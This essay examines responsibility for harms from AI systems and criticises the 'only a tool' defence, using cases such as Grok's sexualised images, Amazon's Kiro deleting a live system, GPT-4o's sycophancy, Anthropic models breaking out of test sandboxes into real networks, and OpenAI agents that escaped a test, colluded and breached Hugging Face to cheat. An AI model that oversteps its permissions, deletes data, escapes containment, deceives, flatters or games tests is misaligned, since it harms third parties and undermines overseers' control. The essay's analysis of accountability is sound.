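Königs distinguishes being to blame from having a moral duty to pay for damage one has caused. A careful manufacturer might owe the family the cost of the hospital treatment because it made money from the toy and the family did nothing to deserve the bill. The law sometimes requires such payments without fault. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes his responsibility gap look wider than it is. If he is right about the careful manufacturer, the parents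 have no one to blame, but they may still be able to ask someone for an explanation and someone for compensation.

### Would gaps do any harm?

Königs argues that even if responsibility gaps exist, they need not trouble us much. His account of when they arise partly answers the fear that they would encourage dangerous behaviour, because a company cannot earn the excuse by being careless. But if outsiders cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, the careless one can save money on testing and claim a gap anyway. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, rejects the idea that people can recognise such gaps and feel no pressure to close them.

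In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) welcomes some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because no option satisfies every moral claim, and the people who make them can carry the burden for years. Delegating the choice to another person only moves the burden, whereas a machine can make the choice without suffering. For example, if two patients need the last intensive-care bed and a program allocates it, no doctor has to feel that she let the other patient die.

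That relief is worth something. But a doctor who chose honestly between the two patients would not have deserved blame anyway, so the program mainly spares her feelings. The hospital must still be able to say who set the rule for allocating beds, and why. Otherwise the second patient's family could never discover that the program had favoured people with better insurance.

### Testing the plea

Someone can plead a gap sincerely and be wrong, because she was careless without noticing. A useful test therefore has to check both her honesty and her care. Four questions do most of the work:

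1. Did she mention the unpredictability beforehand? A manufacturer that really believes nobody can predict its toy has reason to tell customers before they buy it. If the box said the toy was safe for toddlers, and the manufacturer first described it as unpredictable in a letter to the parents' lawyer, the plea looks like an excuse.
2. Is the surprise about the kind of harm or only the details? "Nobody could have known it would learn to gallop" is beside the point if anyone could see that a heavy toy moving on its own might knock a child over.
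3. What did she do about the harms she could foresee? Test results and design changes from before the injury are good evidence. A manufacturer doesn't have to predict galloping in order to limit a toy's speed.
4. Is she asking to escape blame, or to escape everything? A sincere plea is compatible with saying who approved the sale, handing over the toy's records and discussing the hospital bill. An excuse is supposed to make those requests go away.

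The last question can take time to answer, since lawyers often tell their clients to say little while a claim is pending. A few weeks of silence prove nothing, but if the manufacturer never explains why it thought the toy was safe, it has given us no reason to believe that nobody is to blame.

The plea also works only until the first injury, because the manufacturer then knows that its toys can learn to gallop. If it leaves the other toys in people's homes unchanged and another child is hurt, that child's family can blame the manufacturer without first settling whether responsibility gaps exist.

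## Why call AI "only a tool", and whom does that blame?

When a manufacturer claims that nobody could have controlled its robot toy, one answer is that the toy is only a thing the manufacturer designed and sold. Several philosophers and computer scientists want people to talk about all AI this way, so that nobody can escape responsibility by blaming it. But companies also call their AI a tool, often to blame whoever was using it.

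### The case for the word

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made an early version of the argument in a 2010 essay called *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She later regretted the title, because the word "slaves" cannot be separated from its human history. She argued that people remain responsible for what robots do because they own them completely and either set their goals or choose how the robots will acquire them. Someone who sees a robot as a colleague may feel that she owes it something, and may let it take blame that belongs to its owner. Bryson concluded that companies should build and market robots so that people don't make this mistake. Careful language will achieve little if the machine's face and name suggest a person.

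In 2011 Bryson and other researchers in Britain published *Principles of Robotics*. One principle is that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. Another is that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. A pedestrian knocked over by an unmarked delivery robot needs the second principle at least as much as the first, because knowing that some human is responsible doesn't help her if she can't find out who.

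Bryson and Chris Schmitz give another reason in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. Penalties influence people because people dislike losing money, rank or freedom and can't simply turn that dislike off. A developer can make a program respond to penalties, but can just as easily remove that response or delete the program's memory of the penalty. Punishing the software therefore gives nobody a lasting reason to behave better, but punishing its owner might.

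Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio are more concerned with the word "autonomous". In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), they argue that people hear it and imagine something like human autonomy, when engineers mean something much more limited. The result is what they call *sociotechnical blindness*, in which people overlook the humans involved at every stage of designing and running an AI system. Medsker and Virmani's *The accountability vacuum* (2026) makes a similar complaint about accident reports. "Autonomous behaviour" sounds like a full explanation of a failure, so readers may not ask who gave the system its permissions.

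Johnson and Verdicchio accept that machines contribute to outcomes. Their 2019 article discusses the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The fraud depended on the software, so they credit it with *causal agency*, but they reserve *intentional agency* for humans. They then extend this analysis to more autonomous AI. Volkswagen is an easy case, though, because people at the company wanted the result the software produced. Nobody wanted a coding agent to delete PocketOS's database. People intended to build the agent, install it and give it access, and these intentions are much further from the harm.

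Rehak (2025) presents a recent version of the tool view in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*. He argues that AI systems get their purposes from outside, and that developers chose even the randomness in a chatbot's answers. In his view, calling such a system an agent "only diverts from the actually responsible organizations" that build, buy and use it. He goes too far in attributing errors to design decisions, since a developer who overlooks a fault hasn't chosen it. But his advice to direct complaints to those organizations doesn't depend on that claim.

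News coverage of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows why the advice is useful. In January 2026 many news outlets reported that Grok had apologised for producing sexualised images of minors. User Mag pointed out that a chatbot cannot apologise, and that users had prompted Grok for the "apologies". The safety team at X, the social network where Grok had posted the images, had put out a statement that did not apologise for what Grok could do, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Someone who read only the headlines could easily have thought that the company had apologised.

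### A pen and a product

"Tool" can mean an *instrument* that carries out its user's intentions. If someone writes a threatening letter, the writer is responsible for the threat, not the company that made the pen. But a tool is also a *product*. If the pen's ink burns the skin of anyone who touches it, the writer has done nothing wrong, and the manufacturer has to explain how it designed and tested the ink.

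An AI system, like a pen, can be both a tool and a product. The *Principles of Robotics* describe robots as multi-use tools and, separately, as products that should be designed to be safe. Bryson and Rehak need the idea of a product to argue that the companies are responsible. Rehak, for example, supports his view by observing that manufacturers and operators modify systems that do not work properly, which is a reason to hold the manufacturers and operators responsible.

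A company can correctly say that its AI is only a tool, and then act as though only the user could have done anything wrong. This mistakenly treats the user's responsibility as a reason to ignore the company's.

Calling AI a product does not make its maker responsible for every harm, either. A kitchen knife has to be sharp, and its use in a murder does not show that it was defective. The maker's responsibility depends on what the user asked for, what the product added and what the maker could reasonably have prevented.

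### "Blaming a pen"

In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit pictures posted on the network with Grok. Many used it to digitally undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*).

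An X user called DogeDesigner defended Grok by comparing it to a pen: "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does" (quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Warns Users Of Grok AI Against Creating Illegal Content*). Musk replied that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, according to The Week (2026). X's safety team then said much the same.

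These users deserve blame for requesting sexual images of people who had not agreed to them, and xAI's missing safeguards don't excuse that. But xAI had made many decisions too, and *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) lists several. In Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company adds to every request, xAI wrote that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily imply that someone was underage. Grok could label an image as unsuitable for viewing at work, so xAI could have used the same detection to block it. And unlike most image software, Grok published its results directly on a social network.

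The comparison to a pen may be wrong even about users, who may not have decided everything Grok produced. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI over sexualised images of her, including an assault video made from a television interview. She alleges that the video contained elements no user had requested, such as men pulling up her clothing. She also alleges that Grok's system prompt specified "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). These were still allegations in July, when xAI had not filed a defence.

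Asato's lawyers also call Grok a tool. They intend to argue, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, that the companies developing AI are responsible for how they design those tools. DogeDesigner would presumably agree that Grok is a tool but deny that the company behind it is responsible for its design.

xAI made the pen argument in more formal terms before a court in Amsterdam. It said that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did, Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. In March the court ordered xAI to stop producing sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent. It held that xAI controlled what Grok could do and was therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not the users were also liable. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, notes that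 the penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

This urgent ruling decided what had to stop and left open who owed the victims compensation, but it gave a sensible answer to the pen argument. The police would have to find thousands of often anonymous users one at a time, while xAI could change Grok for all of them at once. xAI said it had already done so. But on 9 March, the day the companies wrote to deny that Grok could still make such images, the organisation that had brought the case used Grok to make a sexualised video from a single photograph.

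### "User error"

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in December 2025 after its engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, change a live system. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times reported that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system, and that the outage lasted 13 hours.

Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the outage had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

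Amazon's statement is partly right, because overly broad permissions are dangerous whoever has them, as they were at PocketOS. They explain how Kiro was able to delete the system. But a person with the same permissions would still have had to decide to delete it, and the statement doesn't explain why Kiro did.

"User error" also usually suggests a customer's mistake, but the user here was one of Amazon's own engineers. Amazon had built Kiro, deployed it and set the rules for access, so the phrase could not move responsibility out of the company. It could still protect the reputation of Kiro, which Amazon sells to other companies. A customer deciding whether to buy a coding agent will worry less about an Amazon engineer's mistake than about an agent that deletes things.

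After the outage, Amazon made a second person's review mandatory for access to live systems, a change that went beyond its explanation of what had gone wrong. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had been working with an operator's permissions and without that requirement. If the lack of a review helped cause the outage, whoever decided that Kiro could work without one should also answer for that decision.

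Amazon described a later problem at its online shop a little differently. It said that only one of several recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that in that case its systems had let an engineering team's "user error" do more damage than it should have. This account is better because it admits that a well-designed system limits the effects of mistakes. However, Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had at first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. The person who removed it may have been correcting an error, but that is harder to believe because Amazon did not say what the error was.

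### "Misuse"

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, for "designing and distributing a defective product" and failing to warn of its dangers. OpenAI answered in November that his death was due at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (both sides quoted in TechSpot). OpenAI was describing ChatGPT as a tool he had used wrongly, rather than the faulty product his parents described.

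Lawyers tend to list every defence that might help, so the filing may not show what people at OpenAI believe. The company also made factual claims that would matter whether or not ChatGPT is only a tool. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

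But these claims fit poorly with the word "unforeseeable". If ChatGPT regularly responds to suicidal users by telling them to seek help, OpenAI must have foreseen that suicidal people would talk to it. "Misuse" is also a strange word for what Raine did. People are supposed to talk to a chatbot, and he talked to it about what was troubling him. *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reports that the Raine family's lawyer spoke of "months of encouragement from ChatGPT". Whether that is right depends on what ChatGPT wrote, regardless of any rule in the terms of use.

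The argument from misuse is stronger when a user sets out to hurt someone else. OpenAI is also being sued over claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The gunman is plainly responsible for the shooting. If ChatGPT did encourage him, OpenAI would bear some responsibility too, but he would be no less guilty.

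Companies that blame "the user" may mean very different people. With Grok, they were strangers who wanted to humiliate women; at Amazon, it was an employee; and in the Raine case, it was a boy who had died. Comparing AI to a pen makes the argument look better than it is, because we imagine a competent adult who knows exactly what she wants to write.

### The person in the driver's seat

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes a *moral crumple zone* as a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it by letting the blame fall on the nearest human.

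Elish's article discusses the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit her as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

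The investigators also found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it changed the classification it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. When it detected that a crash was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited another second because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent unnecessary braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and the previous autumn it had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

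A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because watching the road was her job and she could probably have braked in time if she had been doing it. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and the investigators criticised Uber for doing too little about this. Uber relied on one person's attention to make up for software that could not recognise a pedestrian outside a crossing. Vasquez was at fault, but many people had contributed to the failure and prosecutors charged only her.

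In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame when two drivers share control of a car. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. It had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants blamed the machine less than they would have otherwise.

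Participants blamed the machine when it alone was at fault, so a belief that machines cannot really be blamed does not explain their answers. It seems that people will blame a machine unless a human in the car also did something wrong. The researchers worried that juries would therefore do too little to make manufacturers improve their cars, and suggested that governments set safety standards instead. These cases were invented, and a jury would hear much more evidence, but in Vasquez's case, too, the car failed and a human did not step in.

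Medsker and Virmani apply Elish's idea to Amazon, where they say the engineer took the blame for a deletion she could not have interrupted. That overstates the case a little, because Amazon didn't name anyone and its statement criticised how access had been set up. Their account is right about the order of events, however. An operator needs time to stop a machine, and the engineers using Kiro may have had none.

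### Who could have stopped it?

The effect of calling an AI "only a tool" depends on who says it and to whom. When a rejected tenant tells a letting agency that the scoring program is only its tool, she is asking the agency to explain itself, because the agency bought the program and can stop using it. But when a company tells a user or an employee that its AI is only a tool, it is usually asking that person to take responsibility for something the company designed.

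The company is sometimes right to blame the user. The user may have wanted the harm, like the people who used Grok to undress women, or been careless with a reasonably safe product. Medsker and Virmani's conditions for real human oversight are a good test for cases of possible carelessness. They think someone who approves an AI system's actions needs to know why the system proposes them and whether they can be reversed, and needs enough time to consider them before the system acts. The system's design, not just company policy, must also give that person the power to refuse.

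Bryson and Schmitz, who also warn about moral crumple zones, give the example of an AI program that a person can check. It compares two documents and highlights the points on which they disagree. A clerk doesn't have to understand how the program works, because she can read both documents and see whether it has found the right passages. If she approves its results without looking, it is fair to tell her that the program is only a tool and that checking it was her job.

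Now suppose her manager gives her 400 pairs of documents to approve in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each pair, with no breaks, and she misses a disagreement that costs someone a benefit payment. The program is still only a tool, and checking it is still her job, but the manager set a workload that left her without time to do it.

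## What goes unnoticed when an AI system is treated as a mere tool?

Calling an AI system a tool can lead people to blame the wrong person. It can also lead them to stop investigating too soon, even when nobody is trying to escape blame. If they blame every harm on a bad instruction or a careless user, nobody examines what the system tends to do under ordinary instructions, and the next user suffers the same harm.

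The clerk at the dental practice asked her AI agent only to free up some space, but it deleted ten years of X-rays. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent oversteps like this once in every 1,000 tasks, and that each practice gives it five tasks a day, 200 days a year. Each practice can then expect about one such incident a year. An owner who sees only one incident will probably conclude that the clerk phrased her request badly, and may send her on a course. But if 10,000 practices use the agent, there will be about 10,000 incidents a year, and courses for clerks will prevent few of them.

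### Noticing what people have handed over

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, warn against ruling out in advance that an AI system could have agency. They do not mean consciousness or moral agency. They treat agency as a matter of degree, and name four characteristics that tend to increase it:

- *Underspecification*: the system can reach a goal although nobody has specified how.
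- *Directness of impact*: its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- *Goal-directedness*: it behaves as though its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: it makes decisions that build on one another, or predictions about the distant future.

Their example is a literature review. A researcher with a search engine types the queries, opens the papers and decides which are relevant. With a more agentic system, she names the topic and receives the review. If the review omits an important paper, someone who thinks of the system as a tool like a pen will look for the mistake in her request, even though the system selected the papers.

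Chan and colleagues respond partly to Johnson and Verdicchio, who hold that designers control how their systems behave. They share the worry that talk of autonomous machines hides the people involved, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who think AI agency is impossible will not recognise when they are giving up their own agency to a machine. But they also insist that an AI system's agency does not reduce humans' moral responsibility. Similarly, an employer can be liable for carelessly hiring someone who then hurts people, even though the employee is also an agent.

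The conclusion is a little too strong. An engineer can call a system a tool and still keep a careful list of the decisions she has left to it. The argument works best against people who use the word "tool" as a reason not to make the list. PocketOS could have made such a list before its coding agent deleted the company's database. Nobody had specified how the agent should deal with a login problem, and it could change the live data without anyone's approval.

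### Same task, different model

One way to test whether the system contributed to a harm is to give different systems the same task. If the instructions fully explained the harm, the systems would cause it about equally often.

Anthropic made such a comparison when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the new model was less likely to leave its test environment in controlled tests. Changing the model can therefore reduce this behaviour even if users' requests stay the same, and investigators who only rewrote the instructions might leave the worse model in use.

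### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

Anthropic's own first diagnosis largely cleared its models. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to attack made-up targets, and Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

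Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model. Anthropic promised more training to correct one model's behaviour, but most of its remedies, such as checking connections, monitoring tests and supervising vendors, concerned the test environment.

Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, so this was hardly an attempt to escape blame. The diagnosis did not attribute the harm to the product Anthropic sells, however, and an organisation can accept full responsibility for a harm and still be wrong about its cause.

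In September, Anthropic withdrew the diagnosis and identified two faults in the models: recklessness in pursuing a task, and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. The July analysis had relied largely on the models' written reasoning, which often described the real internet as a simulation. To test that explanation, Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident. The copies judged 79 per cent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement at about 1 per cent of the steps in its reasoning.

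The researchers also replayed the incident up to the point where Mythos 5 had committed to a harmful plan, and let several models take the next step. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of the replays, its successor Mythos 5.1 in about 85 per cent, and Opus 5 in all of them. The models had the same instructions and history, so neither can explain the difference.

People who think of AI as an instrument usually try to correct its behaviour by writing better instructions, and another experiment suggests that this is not enough. In July, Anthropic thought that a clear statement of which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. When researchers inserted such a statement just before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time. When they inserted it three steps earlier, the model stopped only 40 per cent of the time. The original run had nearly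 1,900 steps, and these replays could not test whether an instruction at the very start would have steered the model onto a different course.

The configuration mistake also cannot explain a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. The same kind of harm had recurred with the same model in a different setting.

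Anthropic then built simulated tasks to compare its models more widely. Some were security exercises based on the incidents. Others were ordinary programming jobs that a model could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a security exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary in a programming job |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
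| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The program that ran the tests was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures don't estimate what happens in offices. When a model's reasoning treated a security exercise as a simulation, it was also correct. Anthropic considers the behaviour in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack. The table is better evidence that models differ and that the difference depends on the task. Sonnet 4.6 did far better than Mythos 5 in the security exercises but worse in the programming jobs, so a developer can't describe a model's tendency to overstep with a single number.

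The new diagnosis led Anthropic to add tests for these behaviours before release, expand its alignment training, and renew its efforts to remove training tasks that reward misbehaviour. Better control of internet connections would have achieved none of this. Anthropic had also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

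### A chatbot that flattered its users

People can mistake a model's sycophancy, as well as its overstepping, for a user's error. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

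A user might have resigned from her job that weekend after ChatGPT praised her plan to sell candles. Investigators who treated ChatGPT as a mere tool would find that she had asked for encouragement, received it and relied on it too much. They might recommend a notice telling users not to take career advice from a chatbot. They would miss that the same question would probably have produced a more balanced answer a week earlier.

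The difference came from training, so nobody could have discovered its cause by reading one user's conversation. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several *reward signals* and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that several changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

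OpenAI's checks had a similar gap. No test before launch measured flattery, and the safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, which makes sense if harm usually begins with a bad user. These users were ordinary people, and those who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive trial. It later called this "the wrong call".

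Investigating the model raised questions about the decisions people had made at OpenAI, which were more useful than asking whether a user had been gullible. OpenAI had to explain why it added the new signal and why it gave so little weight to its testers. It also changed its launch process so that problems such as deception and unreliability could block a release even without precise measurements.

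### A model that never reached its customers

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model. The model was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

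OpenAI found these problems in its own tests, so there was no careless customer to blame. If it had released the model and an agent had then exceeded its task at some company, an inquiry into the user's conduct would probably have found vague instructions or overly broad permissions. The company could have tightened both, but that would not have addressed the deception, and a user who receives a false report of what an agent did doesn't know that anything needs fixing.

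*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. This was its main attraction, but it would also have made the problem worse, because users have fewer chances to see an agent overstep when it needs less help from them. Press reports about internal tests are weaker evidence than Anthropic's published replays, but OpenAI shelved the model despite a strong commercial reason to launch it.

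### Does any of this require agency?

Someone who prefers to call AI a tool can accept all of these findings, because a tool is a product and can have defects of its own. When a car's brakes fail, investigators examine the brakes as well as the driver, without having to call the brakes an agent. Rehak would add that OpenAI's withdrawal of its update is what manufacturers do with a faulty tool.

Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from mistakes or bugs, and GPT-4o helps to explain why. A buggy program fails to do what its makers built it to do, whereas the flattering model did well on the signals OpenAI had chosen. But a product can work exactly as planned and still be badly designed, like a ladder too narrow to stand firmly. The reply about products is therefore right on its main point, that people can investigate an AI system's contribution to a harm without crediting it with agency.

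Investigators have to examine an AI system differently from a failed brake, which an engineer can take apart. When Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning, it found no single root cause. Such a tendency shows up as a rate over many runs, and the rate can change with the task or with how recently someone repeated the rules. Investigators who call the system a product and then look for a broken part may find nothing and go back to blaming the user.

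Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the model is usually the right place to address safety problems. Their *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil in March 2024, argues that most questions about safety make sense only for a particular setting. For example, a criminal may ask a model to write an email about an urgent deadline, then add a link to a page that steals passwords. The email is ordinary and the model never sees the page, so it could reliably prevent this misuse only by refusing to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of dangerous sites are a better defence.

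This argument is persuasive about hidden misuse, the essay's main subject. Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies "less strongly" to accidents, and they still see some use in testing and aligning models. The flattering version of GPT-4o gave bad answers to people who were asking in good faith. Its failure did not come from missing information about their purposes, and an email scanner would not have helped them.

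Still, the setting matters in accidents too. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated from the internet. OpenAI reduced much of the flattery by changing the standing instructions, before it restored the old model. One model can also pose different risks to different customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

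*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls a system's safety in its context of use "downstream", as when engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns features of a model that matter beyond any one application, such as an ability to evade human control. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. Anthropic needed both kinds of measure, because isolation would have prevented the break-ins in its own tests but was no remedy for what Mythos 5 did when testers wanted it to have internet access.

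People should not close an inquiry with "user error" until someone has tried the same request on another model, and the same model with other users. This is all that remains of the worry about treating AI as a mere tool, and it is a narrower claim than saying that AI systems are agents or that models matter more than their surroundings.

The owner of the dental practice can't do much of this alone. She could copy her files and repeat the clerk's request 20 times, but if the agent oversteps once in 1,000 tasks, there is a 98 per cent chance that nothing will go wrong. She would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the problem at least once. The developer can run that many, and it also receives complaints from other practices. If it answers each complaint with advice on writing clearer instructions, each owner will keep thinking her clerk was careless.

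## Who was responsible when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a closed test environment, worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did so to help them cheat on the test. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents they were.

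People made both errors about this incident. Headline writers blamed the break-in on "rogue" agents, as if nobody at OpenAI had played a part, while some engineers replied that AI had little to do with it.

OpenAI trained the models, ran them on its own computers and set them the task, so it was the developer, the deployer and the user. Other people contributed to the break-in, for example through flaws in a supplier's software and credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. But only OpenAI could decide whether the test went ahead, and its staff made that decision several times.

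### Nine weeks of warnings

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI mentions no response |
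| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required" |
| 5 and 6 July | After an outage, responders found signs that an intruder had administrator control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew of and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | OpenAI mentions no new warning | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
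| 10 to 13 July | OpenAI did not notice the break-in | Nothing; Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert revealed agents inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped ExploitGym and linked the agents to the break-in |
| 23 to 29 July | Staff found one more version of the experimental model still running | They shut down the model family by 23 July, ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and shut down the leftover version on 29 July |

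Hugging Face's account supports the July dates. According to the summary in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face dates the first recovered action to 9 July, on a system outside the company, and the entry into its production systems to 11 July. OpenAI starts its account of the break-in on 10 July because the agents found usable Hugging Face credentials that day.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July. It estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board after that and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

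This outside check had limits. OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from the published text. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated the incident. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The evidence about the agents is still fairly good, but OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew in May and June. Its admissions are embarrassing enough that they are probably true, though outsiders cannot tell whether there were other warnings.

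*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 days from the first sighting to the last shutdown. The count is correct, but it makes OpenAI look slower in July than it was. Staff began stopping ExploitGym less than six hours after the alert on 19 July, and the version of the model they shut down on 29 July was little used. The article also links METR's figure of 1,200 agents to the alert of 27 June, although those agents did not start running until July. The serious delay came before 19 July, when people at OpenAI had warnings but did not connect them.

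### The decision to restart

The agents that attacked Hugging Face began running after OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, so that attack would not have happened if OpenAI had kept the tests off. OpenAI had some reason to think resuming was safe, because it had blocked the weaknesses it knew about. But the agents found another way onto the internet within about a day.

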